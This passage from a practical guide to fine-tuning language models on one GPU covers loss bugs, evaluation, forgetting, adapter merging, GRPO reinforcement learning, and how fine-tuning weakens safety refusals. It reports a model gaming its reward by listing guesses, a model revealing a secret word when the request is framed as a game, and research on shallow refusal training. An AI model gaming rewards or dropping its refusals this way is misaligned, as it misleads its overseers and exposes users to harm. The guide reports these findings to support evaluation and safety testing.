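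Unsloth treats a training loss below 0.2 as a warning sign of overfitting. At a loss of 0.2, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 82%. The threshold is too crude for narrow tasks such as filling in a fixed form, where most tokens are predictable and a loss of 0.2 may be healthy. Unsloth recommends one to three passes through the data for most datasets.

An overfitted adapter may still be usable. Unsloth suggests halving alpha after training, which amounts to averaging the original and the fine-tuned weights:

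W + ½ · (α/r) · BA = ½ · [ W + (W + (α/r) · BA) ]

This weakens the wanted behavior along with the damage, so the user should test a few factors between 0.5 and 1. Testing them takes minutes and requires no new training.

### The gradient-accumulation error of 2024

Some faults come from the software rather than the user's settings. Until October 2024, popular training programs calculated the loss incorrectly when they accumulated gradients over texts of different lengths. Accumulation gave a higher loss than a single large batch, although the two should be equivalent. A researcher named Zhaofeng noticed this in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it three years later.

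One popular theory blamed rounding errors in the sum of the gradients, but summing in 32 bits made no difference. Daniel and Michael Han (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, found the real cause in a division. Let L be the summed loss over a text's answer tokens and m the number of those tokens. For G texts processed one at a time, the two calculations are:

correct: (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_G) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_G)

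faulty: (L₁/m₁ + L₂/m₂ + … + L_G/m_G) / G

Suppose one answer has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 190 tokens with an average loss of 1:

correct: (20 + 190) / 200 = 1.05

faulty: (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5

Under the faulty rule, each token in the short answer counts 19 times as much as a token in the long one. Home users were especially likely to be affected, because their cards have so little memory that they must process one text at a time.

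To confirm the cause, the Hans removed the division, and the loss curves for all combinations of batch size and accumulation coincided. They also compared the finished adapters with one trained with a true batch of 16. The distance between the weights grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as accumulation increased, while unavoidable rounding accounted for only 0.0068. The Hans did not measure whether the affected models gave worse answers.

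They also prove that the faulty loss is always too high, but only by assuming that every text has the same total loss, whatever its length. If the long answer in the example had the higher loss per token, the faulty figure would be too low.

Unsloth published its fix on 15 October 2024, and by 17 October had worked with Hugging Face on a fix for Hugging Face's trainers. According to Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, the trainer now counts the predicted tokens in all the accumulated batches and divides the loss by that total. People who write their own loss function have to use this count in it. Otherwise, the trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps, and the old error can return.

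### Inkling's compressed gates

The small gates in Inkling 2 Mini's repeated layers (6 to 17 of 24) have to stay in 16 bits. Bitsandbytes compressed them because each contains an ordinary linear layer, and the first losses were 3.4 to 3.9 instead of 0.4 to 1.2.

Compressing the gates caused almost all of this damage. The experts were still in 16 bits, and Unsloth restored the normal loss by leaving one gate layer uncompressed. Gates are probably this sensitive because an error in one recurs in every round and grows.

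A user who watched only the slope of the loss curve could have missed the problem, which is visible only in the first value. An adapter can learn to make up for some of the damage, so the loss would probably have fallen from 3.5, but the model would still have been poor. Users of the standard libraries can avoid the fault by adding the gates to the list of layers that bitsandbytes should skip.

### Held-out examples and fair baselines

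A falling loss shows that the model has become better at predicting the training data. To find out whether it has become better at its intended task, the user needs to test it on questions that were not in the training data and compare the results with a baseline.

In *HPC-LLM*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) describe a typical setup. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with QLoRA to help people use university computing clusters. They set aside 5% of the examples, measured the loss on them every 100 steps and kept the version with the lowest loss.

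Their final comparison is much weaker. They tested the result against five other models but not against the original Llama 3.1 8B, so nobody can tell whether the training helped. On their main quality measure, a similarity score called BERTScore, the fine-tuned model came last in both of their test runs:

| Model | Size | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | 0.846 | 0.845 |
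| TinyLlama | 1.1B | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14B | – | 0.832 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.808 | 0.831 |

Shahin and Alsmadi stress that their fine-tuned model scored within 0.001 of a 14B model. But the far smaller TinyLlama beat both, which suggests that the measure is a weak indicator of the advice's quality. The fine-tuned model's score also changed by 0.023 between the runs, more than the gap between any two models in the second run.

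A useful comparison tests the fine-tuned model against the original model twice, once with the plain request and once with the best prompt the user can write, with a few sample answers in that prompt. If the fine-tuned model beats the original only with the plain request, a better prompt might have been enough. All versions should run with the same precision, template and reasoning effort.

The number of test questions limits what the user can conclude. For a pass rate p on n questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

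1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At a pass rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 15 points for 36 questions, 7 points for 150 and 4 points for 500. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recalls a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

When two models answer the same questions, counting only the questions that one passes and the other fails gives a more precise comparison. If the fine-tuned model alone passes 25 questions and the original alone passes 10, the difference divided by the square root of the total is 15/√35 ≈ 2.5. A value above about 2 would be unlikely to arise by chance, so this improvement is probably real.

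### What Guanaco's scores were worth

Guanaco is the best-known example of how hard it is to judge a fine-tuned chatbot. All sizes of the model were trained on the top-ranked reply at each point in the OASST1 conversations, and the 33B version took under 12 hours to train on a 24 GB card. The headline result in *QLoRA* is that the 65B version reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score.

That figure comes from 80 prompts, with GPT-4 marking both chatbots' replies out of ten. The 95% confidence interval is 4.4 percentage points either way, so the model could be slightly better than ChatGPT or clearly worse. The intervals for the 33B version (97.8%) and Vicuna 13B (94.9%), a chatbot from another group, overlap with this one.

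GPT-4 also gave higher scores to whichever reply came first. Guanaco 65B scored 101.9% when its reply came before ChatGPT's and 96.7% when it came after. The order changed the score of a weaker model, trained on FLAN v2, by more than 22 points. Dettmers and colleagues therefore averaged both orders, which is good practice whenever a model is the judge.

Dettmers and colleagues then ran a tournament in which judges picked the better of two replies to the same prompt. Human judges ranked the 7B version of Guanaco third of eight systems, above the 33B version and ChatGPT, while GPT-4 ranked it last. GPT-4 also rated its own replies much more highly than the human judges did. The human ranking of the 7B model may be wrong, since the judges were paid online workers who may have rewarded a confident style. Even the researchers often disagreed with one another when comparing replies from Guanaco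 65B and ChatGPT.

The results also depended on the choice of prompts. GPT-4 ranked Guanaco 65B above ChatGPT on the 80 prompts, but just below it on a larger set of 953 user messages. These disagreements help explain why Dettmers and colleagues warned against trusting such benchmarks.

Dettmers and colleagues looked for patterns in Guanaco's ordinary replies, then wrote prompts designed to break the model. They found faults that the scores did not show. Asked to factorise 1833, Guanaco called it prime and then listed factors that multiply to 306. It refused to reverse the words in a harmless sentence. It kept a word secret when asked for it directly but revealed it when the user called the request a game. An hour of this kind of testing is worthwhile for a home project too.

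### Measurements of lost skills

A model can improve on the new task and get worse at almost everything else. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B on narrow datasets and ran 15 general tests before and after training. Twelve of the tests are multiple choice, and the other three require written solutions to mathematics problems (MATH) or programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP).

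| Qwen2.5-7B trained on | Mean of 12 choice tests | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 65.8 | 39.3 | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| DROP, questions about a passage | 66.9 | 33.4 | 51.8 | 58.8 |
| LEDGAR, types of contract clause | 61.3 | 3.6 | 22.0 | 28.8 |
| SNIPS, types of voice command | 57.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

After training on voice commands, the model could not solve any mathematics problems, yet its scores on multiple-choice tests fell by only 8 points. Someone who checked only multiple-choice questions would have seen a moderate decline and missed the failure in mathematics.

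The model had probably not lost its skills. Training on thousands of one-word labels may have taught it to answer everything briefly, which ruins solutions that take several steps. Tang and colleagues left the fine-tuned weights alone and attached a small correcting network, about 0.13% of the model's size, which raised the MATH score from 0.0 to 35.8. A network that small could hardly have taught the model mathematics from scratch.

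Other runs do little damage. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with QLoRA to write programs in FORM, an algebra language. The paper reports these scores:

| Test | Before | After | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 76.5% | 73.9% | 9,183 |
| GSM8K | 92.0% | 90.5% | 200 |
| HumanEval | 63.4% | 62.8% | 164 |

Only the MMLU drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because only that test is large enough. The other two drops amount to three questions and one question. The paper credits QLoRA with preventing forgetting because it trains so few parameters, but Tang and colleagues also used small adapters, and their results contradict this as a general rule. The data and the strength of training matter more. Even in *QLoRA*, the 13B LLaMA's MMLU score fell from 46.9 to 33.3 after training on the Self-Instruct dataset.

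*Industrial-Instruction* (2026) concludes that nobody can predict forgetting from the training method, so it has to be measured. It used the full MMLU test before and after training, which would catch a loss of knowledge but can miss other losses, as Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) show in *CapTrack*. They trained seven models of up to 80B parameters on legal or medical data and tested them on 28 benchmarks. An 80B Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% on following instructions, but its reliability across languages fell by 16.4%.

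Larger models did not consistently forget less in these experiments, and no countermeasure worked for every skill. Methods that kept the model close to its original state reduced both forgetting and improvement on the new task.

About 50 questions each in mathematics, programming and a second language would reveal a collapse like the one after SNIPS, so a home user doesn't need 28 benchmarks. If the model has to produce a fixed format, call tools or remember instructions over several turns, those abilities need testing too. Refusals of harmful requests need a separate test.

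### Keeping the adapter or merging it

Once the result has passed these checks, Unsloth can save it in several forms. For the 27B model, the sizes are approximately:

| Form | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter alone | 0.2 GB | Loads beside the same base model |
| Merged model in 16 bits | 54 GB | Runs on a server or serves as the source for conversion |
| Merged model in GGUF format, about 5 bits per weight | 16 GB | Runs in desktop programs based on llama.cpp, such as Ollama |

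A separate adapter is the safest choice because it leaves the base model untouched, and the user can remove the adapter or switch to another. However, the model runs more slowly. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that processing the prompt took 5.6% longer and generating text took 24% longer, though this was in one run with one setup.

Merging removes this delay by permanently adding the adapter to the weights. The sum must then be stored in some number format, and rounding can erase part of what the model learned. A 16-bit weight must change by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of its value for the stored number to change. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* reports that after merging a 120B model into 16-bit weights, only 34% of the update remained, measured by its overall size. In a version with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, 7% remained, with none in the 4-bit layers.

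These figures are a warning, but they don't predict the result of a typical training run at home, because that model's developers deliberately kept the update tiny, at about 0.01% of the size of the weights. Larger updates survive better. In the same run, the share that survived rose from 7% after five steps to 34% after a hundred. To address the loss, the developers rounded the merged weights at every training step, so that the adapter learned only changes that would last.

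### Compressing a merged model again

Li and colleagues tested the worst case, a merge into a model whose weights are already in 4 bits. They trained models to sort messages from bank customers into 77 categories, then expanded the weights, added the adapter and rounded everything back to 4 bits:

| Model | Original | With separate adapter | After merging and rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (NVFP4) | 49.2% | 93.0% | 55.6% |
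| Qwen3-30B-A3B (NVFP4) | 69.6% | 92.8% | 69.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B (MXFP4) | 73.9% | 91.7% | 90.9% |

For the Qwen model, merging erased the entire improvement. Each stored weight already equals one of the allowed values, and the small amount added by merging rarely moves it more than halfway to the next, so rounding restores the original model. gpt-oss-120B lost only a little of its improvement, but the reason is unclear because it differs from the other models in size and design as well as format.

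A method called GPTQ avoids most of the damage. It uses sample texts to choose rounding that keeps a layer's output, not just each weight, close to the target. On Llama, it kept 94% of the improvement, compared with 15% for simple rounding.

QLoRA adds a complication of its own. The adapter trained beside the rounded 4-bit weights, here called W₄, but many people merge it into the original 16-bit weights W:

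model during training: W₄ + (α/r) · BA

model after merging: W + (α/r) · BA

Any correction the adapter learned for rounding error then no longer applies, because W does not contain that error. Merging into an expanded copy of W₄ avoids this, and the 16-bit result closely matches the trained model. But if the user compresses the merged copy to NF4 again, the adapter's changes can be lost, because the weights started on values NF4 allows and small changes can round back to them. This happened in the experiments on Llama and Qwen.

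The example block from the section on 4-bit storage shows the difference. Two of its neighbouring values are 0.0197 and 0.0270, about 0.0073 apart. Suppose the adapter adds 0.001 to every weight. If the weights all start exactly at 0.0197, they round back to it and nothing changes. The original 16-bit weights lie anywhere between the two values, so the same addition pushes about one in seven of them past the halfway point. Those weights now round to 0.0270 instead of 0.0197, a change of 0.0073 each, which averages to 0.001 across all the weights.

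By this reasoning, someone who wants a small file for local use should merge into the original 16-bit weights and compress only once. The change from fine-tuning is then preserved on average, with about as much rounding noise as in any 4-bit model. Li and colleagues expect the same heavy loss with this method, but they did not test it, and their explanation depends on the weights already being at 4-bit values.

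Unsloth's *Fine-tuning LLMs Guide* reasonably advises people who want to run a model in 4 bits to train it in 4 bits too, but two 4-bit formats can have quite different values. When Li and colleagues trained an adapter for NVFP4's scales and merged it into a model with MXFP4's coarser ones, accuracy on the bank messages fell by 13 points.

Each conversion can change the model, so the final test should use the exported file in the program that will run it, with the same held-out questions as before. If the answers are garbled or never end, the conversion probably lost the chat template or end marker. If they are fluent but sound like the original model, rounding may have erased the adapter's changes, and the simplest fix is to load the adapter separately.

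## Reinforcement learning on one card

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce existing answers, while reinforcement learning needs only questions and a way to score answers. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This suits tasks whose results are easier to check than to demonstrate, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that has to pass tests. Reinforcement learning is much slower than supervised fine-tuning because the model has to write its own training texts.

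### One group of four answers

Most small projects use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the model will do on each question, and rewards answers that beat the prediction. That network is usually about as large as the model. GRPO does without it and compares each answer with the others in its group:

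advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Verma gives the example of a mathematics question that the model answers four times, with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5:

right answers: (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1

wrong answers: (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1

Training then raises the probability of every token in the two right answers and lowers it in the two wrong ones. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and that of each wrong answer −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. The method is crude because it also lowers the probability of correct steps in a wrong answer, an error that can average out only over many answers.

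GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. For each token, the program divides the current probability by the probability at the time of writing, and maximises

the smaller of: ratio × advantage, and (ratio kept between 0.8 and 1.2) × advantage

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when the model wrote it. Training stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.36 if the answer was right, and stops lowering it at 0.24 if the answer was wrong. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting from the original. With LoRA, the program can get the original model's probabilities by switching off the adapter, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model.

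The loss is a poor guide to progress here, and the average score is more useful. If each batch is used for only one update, every ratio is 1 and the advantages in each group sum to zero, so the loss is zero (apart from any penalty) even while the model learns.

The original formula also averages over the tokens within each answer, so a token in a 2,000-token wrong answer is penalized only a tenth as much as one in a 200-token wrong answer. This can encourage long wrong answers. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes this bias.

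### Why a rank-1 adapter can be enough

Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines argue that this kind of training contains very little information. Each answer changes the weights by

(direction that makes the answer likelier) × advantage

The direction depends only on the model and the text it wrote. Everything the update reveals about which answers are right comes through the advantage, a single number. If an answer can only be right or wrong, that is about one bit, whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. For a run with about 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each:

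10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter used earlier to estimate capacity, it could hold 6 million bits, almost 19 times what it needs. Supervised training on the same number of answers, at 1,000 tokens each, could supply around 320 million bits. Reinforcement learning actually supplies less than its maximum, because a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, for example, yields at most 0.47 bits per answer.

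Experiments by Thinking Machines supported the argument. The group first trained Llama 3.1 8B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH. On both, rank 1 reached the same peak score as full fine-tuning, and LoRA worked over a wider range of learning rates. The group chose Llama because Qwen's earlier training already included data that improves mathematics, which would make it harder to see what reinforcement learning added. It then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Different ranks and full fine-tuning produced almost identical learning curves and almost identical results on the separate AIME competition problems.

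Hugging Face repeated the rank-1 test with SmolLM3-3B for 500 steps. The average training score again followed that of full fine-tuning, and the rank-1 run used much less memory.

*QeRL* reports less favourable results for LoRA. At rank 32, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning in all five mathematics comparisons, by 1.6 to 8.3 points. LoRA's limited capacity is unlikely to be the cause, because ranks from 16 to 128 learned at similar speeds in another of the paper's tests. The gap could come from a learning rate that suited LoRA less well than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines guarded against this by trying a range of learning rates for every setup.

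Small adapters may also damage a model less than full fine-tuning does. Verma trained 14B models with reinforcement learning and tested them on AIME with reasoning turned on. The score stayed close to the original 45.8% with LoRA but fell to 22.2% after full fine-tuning in 16 bits. AIME has only 30 questions, but Verma averaged four runs, and a drop that large is hard to dismiss as noise.

The one-bit estimate applies to methods that give each answer a single score at the end. A method that gives feedback on every token, such as on-policy distillation, can supply far more information and might need a larger adapter. Thinking Machines also predicts, but has not shown, that a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million answers. The argument shows only that the adapter has enough capacity, and the model may still fail to find right answers to learn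 from.

### Two jobs in the same memory

On a single card, the model has to alternate between generating answers and training on them. Generation takes most of the time. In a 16-bit run with an 8B Qwen3 model, *QATFactory* reported that generation took 37.5 seconds of a 41.8-second step.

The model writes one token at a time and has to read its weights for each. A 27B model in 4 bits takes about 14 GB, and an RTX 4090 reads roughly 1,000 GB per second, so it could write at most about 70 tokens per second for one answer. Writing a whole group at once helps, because all the answers can share each reading of the weights. But the attention layers keep a cache of numbers for every token so far. For Llama 3.1 8B, that comes to

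2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131 KB per token

Eight answers of 2,048 tokens then need 2.1 GB.

Generating text quickly usually requires a separate program such as vLLM, which would normally load its own copy of the model. Two 4-bit copies of a 27B model take 28 GB, too much for a 24 GB card. LoRA never changes the base weights, so the training program and the generator can share one copy. The generator's cache and the training activations can also use the same memory at different times. Unsloth's Standby option frees the generator's memory during the update. According to Verma, it raised the maximum text length for a 32B model from 3,600 to 6,100 tokens.

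The sleep mode in vLLM can move its weights to main memory or discard them. Verma recommends moving them, because discarding them caused some versions to write gibberish after the first update. Without such a feature, a run that crashes when vLLM reserves 80% of the card's memory may work when it reserves 60%.

Verma also measured the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B at 17.5 to 18 GB in 4 bits. On a 24 GB card, this would leave about 6 GB for the cache, the adapter and the activations. But loading the model temporarily requires about 80 GB of disk space and main memory, because the program converts the 16-bit file as it loads.

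Estimates of what fits on 24 GB differ widely. *vLLM Serving for GRPO Training*, a guide for users of a training program, calls sharing a card between the trainer and vLLM practical only up to about 3B, which would make sense if each holds a 16-bit copy of the model. Unsloth says that Qwen3.8-27B can be trained with reinforcement learning on 24 GB, but its recipe turns off fast generation with vLLM. Unsloth gives no run time. If the model writes ten tokens per second for each answer, a group of 1,500-token answers would take 150 seconds, and 300 groups would take 12.5 hours, not counting the updates. A model of 4B to 8B is a more realistic choice for a first project.

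### Faster writing with NVFP4

Because NF4 slows down writing, *QeRL* replaces it with NVFP4 for both writing and training. Its speed tests used one 80 GB H100. The table gives the speed of a whole training step relative to 16-bit LoRA, with the range covering batch sizes from 2 to 8:

| Model | 16-bit weights | NVFP4 weights | Speed with QLoRA | Speed with QeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.2 GB | 5.9 GB | 0.7–0.8 | 1.2–1.5 |
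| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.6 GB | 10.6 GB | 0.7–0.9 | 1.2–1.4 |

A 32B model also fits on that card. To measure accuracy, the researchers trained on eight H100s and averaged four mathematics tests:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | 16-bit LoRA | NVFP4 LoRA | NVFP4 LoRA with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 37.3 | 35.7 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| 14B | 43.3 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| 32B | 46.2 | 42.2 | 41.4 | 45.6 |

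*QeRL* proposes that rounding errors help by flattening the model's probabilities, which leads it to try more varied answers. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. If rounding errors were useful in themselves, other 4-bit formats should benefit too, but on GSM8K neither NF4 nor MXFP4 beat 16-bit LoRA. The last column adds random noise that shrinks during training. This noise lowered the 7B average, and part of its large gain at 32B comes from about four more correct answers on a 40-question test. The savings in memory and time are better reasons to use the method.

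### Letting other machines write

Someone with one training card can have other computers generate the answers, but those computers need the updated model after every training step. For a 7B model in 16 bits, each update requires sending 14 GB (Hugging Face, *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket*, 2026).

LoRA trains only the adapter, so the rest of the model doesn't need to be sent again after each update. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, September 2026) describes a new TRL feature that sends only the adapter to the machines that generate text. A rank-1 adapter for an 8B model takes about 6 MB, compared with 16 GB for the full weights. The trainer puts the adapter in shared online storage and the other machines load it from there, so they don't need a fast direct connection to the trainer.

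Even laptops can generate the answers used in reinforcement learning. *RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi) describes a run in which 14 Macs in four countries generated answers from an 8.3B mixture-of-experts model while a single data-centre card trained it. The model had to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its score on held-out questions rose from 29% to 63%.

If the machines keep generating answers during an update, some answers come from an older version of the model. The trainer can correct for this by weighting each token by its current probability divided by the one recorded by the machine that generated it. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two programs can also calculate different probabilities from identical model weights, and that this correction does not remove the resulting noise. Once the two programs' calculations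 matched, training stayed stable for 20,000 updates and worked with answers up to 64 versions old.

Alternating between generating answers and training on a single card avoids training on answers from an outdated version of the model, but the generation and training programs can still assign different probabilities to the same text. Before the first update, the ratios between the two programs' probabilities should all be very close to 1. If they aren't, something is wrong with the setup.

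### Run times

Verma reports that some 300 steps of reinforcement learning with a 4B model on mathematics problems took about 28 hours on one H100. At Runpod's November price of $4.39 an hour, that would cost about $123. By contrast, a supervised run on 3,000 examples can finish in about an hour on a much slower card. An example in Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) trains models to work in a group. It takes about five hours on two H200s, the H100's successor, and costs roughly $50.

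Testing during the run can add a lot of time. In one of Verma's projects, which trained a model to search for information over several turns, a training step took about 50 seconds and a full test about 68 minutes, so it makes sense to test rarely or on fewer questions. Verma also advises adding 20% to 30% to the budget for failed runs.

### When every answer gets the same score

If all the answers in a group are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Verma's first serious run had a score of exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard. With a chance *p* of a right answer and G answers per group, the share of groups with both right and wrong answers is

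1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

For groups of eight:

| Chance of a right answer | Groups that teach something |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 34% |

These figures fit Verma's advice to test the unmodified model first and choose questions that it gets right 20% to 80% of the time. If the model scores near zero, easier questions or a short supervised run on a few hundred examples can help it produce some correct answers to learn from. Another option is on-policy distillation, which Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* likens to GRPO, because the model can learn from a teacher model's feedback even when its answers are wrong.

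A score of zero can have a simpler cause, such as a token limit too low for the model to finish its answers. In an early run on an arithmetic puzzle, Verma limited answers to 256 tokens, which cut off every one. A limit of 1,024 cut off only about 3%, and the model almost solved the task.

A model can still be learning when many of its training steps have zero reward. Verma nearly stopped a 32B run because 70% of its steps had no reward, but the model was learning from the rest. Logging the shares of all-wrong and all-right groups makes such cases easier to judge.

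### Rewards that the model can game

Training reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including behavior the user did not intend. For example, a checker that accepts any reply containing the right number rewards a long list of guesses that includes it. Verma saw a reward rise for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Partial credit makes this more likely. Suppose a search task gives one point for a correct answer and up to one more for tidy formatting and sensible searches. The model can earn a point on every question without getting any right. Verma's remedy is to make the extra points depend on correctness. In the strictest version, a wrong answer earns nothing, so a group of wrong answers again gives no training signal. A user may need partial credit early on and a stricter rule later. The final test should count only correct answers to held-out questions, and someone should read a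 sample of them.

### Whether the model gains new abilities

Even when the reward measures success correctly, the gain from training can be smaller than it seems. Verma argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do sometimes, and does not add new abilities. A model that solves a problem in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time. Training could raise its success rate on the first attempt towards 83% without enabling it to solve any new problems.

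One of Verma's 14B models gained 16.7 points on AIME when it always chose the most likely token, but it did worse than the original model with reasoning turned on. Verma concludes that the model had become better at producing the final answer, not at reasoning. The runs had small budgets, so they don't rule out that much longer training adds something new.

Users can check this on their own task by giving the original model many attempts at each question, say 64, and noting which questions it never solves. If the trained model reliably solves some of those, it has probably learned something new. If it improves only on questions the original sometimes got right, sampling several answers from the original and taking the most common one might give much of the same improvement without training.

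## Who can now change a released model, and what happens to its safety training

Hugging Face, the largest public store of AI models, held more than three million models in late 2026. *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, takes that figure from the company's autumn report, which also counts over 170,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Constellation Research quotes the summer report, which listed 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models combined, which puts Meta's total at about 58,000. Between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives were appearing each day.

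In August, Alibaba claimed a much higher count of more than 300,000 (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The two counts probably use different definitions. Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

A derivative may also be a compressed copy or a merger of several models, made without new training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models. In the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, the original had 18 direct descendants, of which 5 were fine-tuned models and 13 were compressed copies. Fine-tuning looks more important when measured by use, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning and 4% to compressed ones.

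### The people behind them

Independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, according to Hugging Face, while companies' share fell from around 70% to 37%. Some of these independents only compress or repackage models. A growing number of uploads come from programs rather than directly from people. In September 2026, programs that identify themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories, according to the autumn report.

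*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined the adapters published for seven popular base models by 24 November. Of 8,530 repositories, 7,051 held a LoRA adapter with a readable rank. The median rank was 16, and three quarters of the adapters covered all the linear layers, so most makers use roughly the settings that research on LoRA supports. Ten accounts uploaded 32% of the sample, and 1% of the adapters received 30% of the month's downloads. Far fewer people therefore make adapters that others use than the repository counts suggest.

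Their purposes are harder to establish, because many makers don't state them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a search through 1,253 fine-tuned versions and adapters of Llama 3.2 1B. A keyword filter kept 521 of their descriptions, and a language model judged what each one documented. It found 422 that named the task, 148 that named the training data and 60 that mentioned any safety aim or measure. Those 60 are under 5% of the 1,253, though the filter and the language model could both have missed some. Someone who downloads an altered model usually can't tell from its page whether anyone checked its refusals.

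Laufer and colleagues found that model descriptions are shorter and rely more on templates in descendants than in their parents. These later descriptions can easily omit safety information that the original developer wrote.

### Harmless examples can weaken refusals

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in its training, and further training can undo part of this even when nobody intends it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on ordinary public datasets, including Alpaca, after removing any safety-related questions. They then sent the models harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. Llama 2 7B gave fully harmful replies to 0.3% of the requests before fine-tuning and to about 16% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, the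 share rose from 5.5% to about 32%.

Both models still declined most of the requests, and Qi and colleagues describe the damage from harmless data as smaller than that from harmful data. But the creators of these datasets only wanted a helpful assistant, and a home user with similar data would have no reason to suspect a problem. In the same experiments, higher learning rates and smaller batches tended to make the safety damage worse. Home users can get the effect of a larger batch through gradient accumulation, and they can choose the lower of two learning rates that teach the task equally well.

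A follow-up, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), tested two newer models that fit easily on a gaming card, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, after training on 14,624 examples from each of two harmless datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. Refusals weakened again, but the amount varied widely with small changes in the training setup, so a percentage from one training run is a poor guide to the result of another.

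None of these figures is for Qwen3.8-27B or Inkling 2 Mini, whose developers may have trained refusals more thoroughly. Users can check by giving the model a fixed set of harmful requests before and after training and comparing how many it refuses. The set should include harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, because a model can also start refusing requests it should answer. Both tests should use the same precision, because the *SafetyRepro* comparison showed that 4-bit storage alone can change such scores.

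### Why refusals are easy to lose

One likely cause is ordinary forgetting. A dataset such as Alpaca consists of thousands of requests that all receive a helpful answer, so training on it never rewards the model for declining. Qi and colleagues also point to a conflict between helpfulness and safety, since training a model to be more helpful pushes it towards answering everything.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), offers a more specific explanation. They compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, on replies to harmful requests. The safety-trained and base models gave very different probabilities for the first few tokens and similar ones after that. Safety training had mostly taught the models to open with a refusal. If a reply started with a compliant phrase instead, the model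 tended to continue much as the base model would have.

A small calculation shows how little has to change if everything depends on the opening. Suppose a model starts its reply to some request with a refusal 99% of the time and with an answer 1% of the time. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the output scores, so the gap between the two scores is

log(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.6

If fine-tuning raises the score for answering by 4.6 relative to the score for refusing, the model becomes equally likely to begin with an answer or a refusal. Training on thousands of examples that begin with a direct answer pushes the scores in that direction. When researchers kept the probabilities of the first few tokens close to their original values during fine-tuning, the models kept more of their refusals, which is good evidence that changing the opening tokens helps cause the loss of refusals.

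A second explanation for the weakness is that refusals depend on few of a model's weights. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the share at about 3%. Freezing those weights during fine-tuning did not preserve the refusals, so their small number can't fully explain the weakness. Fine-tuning can apparently stop a model from refusing by changing other weights.

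### Emergent misalignment

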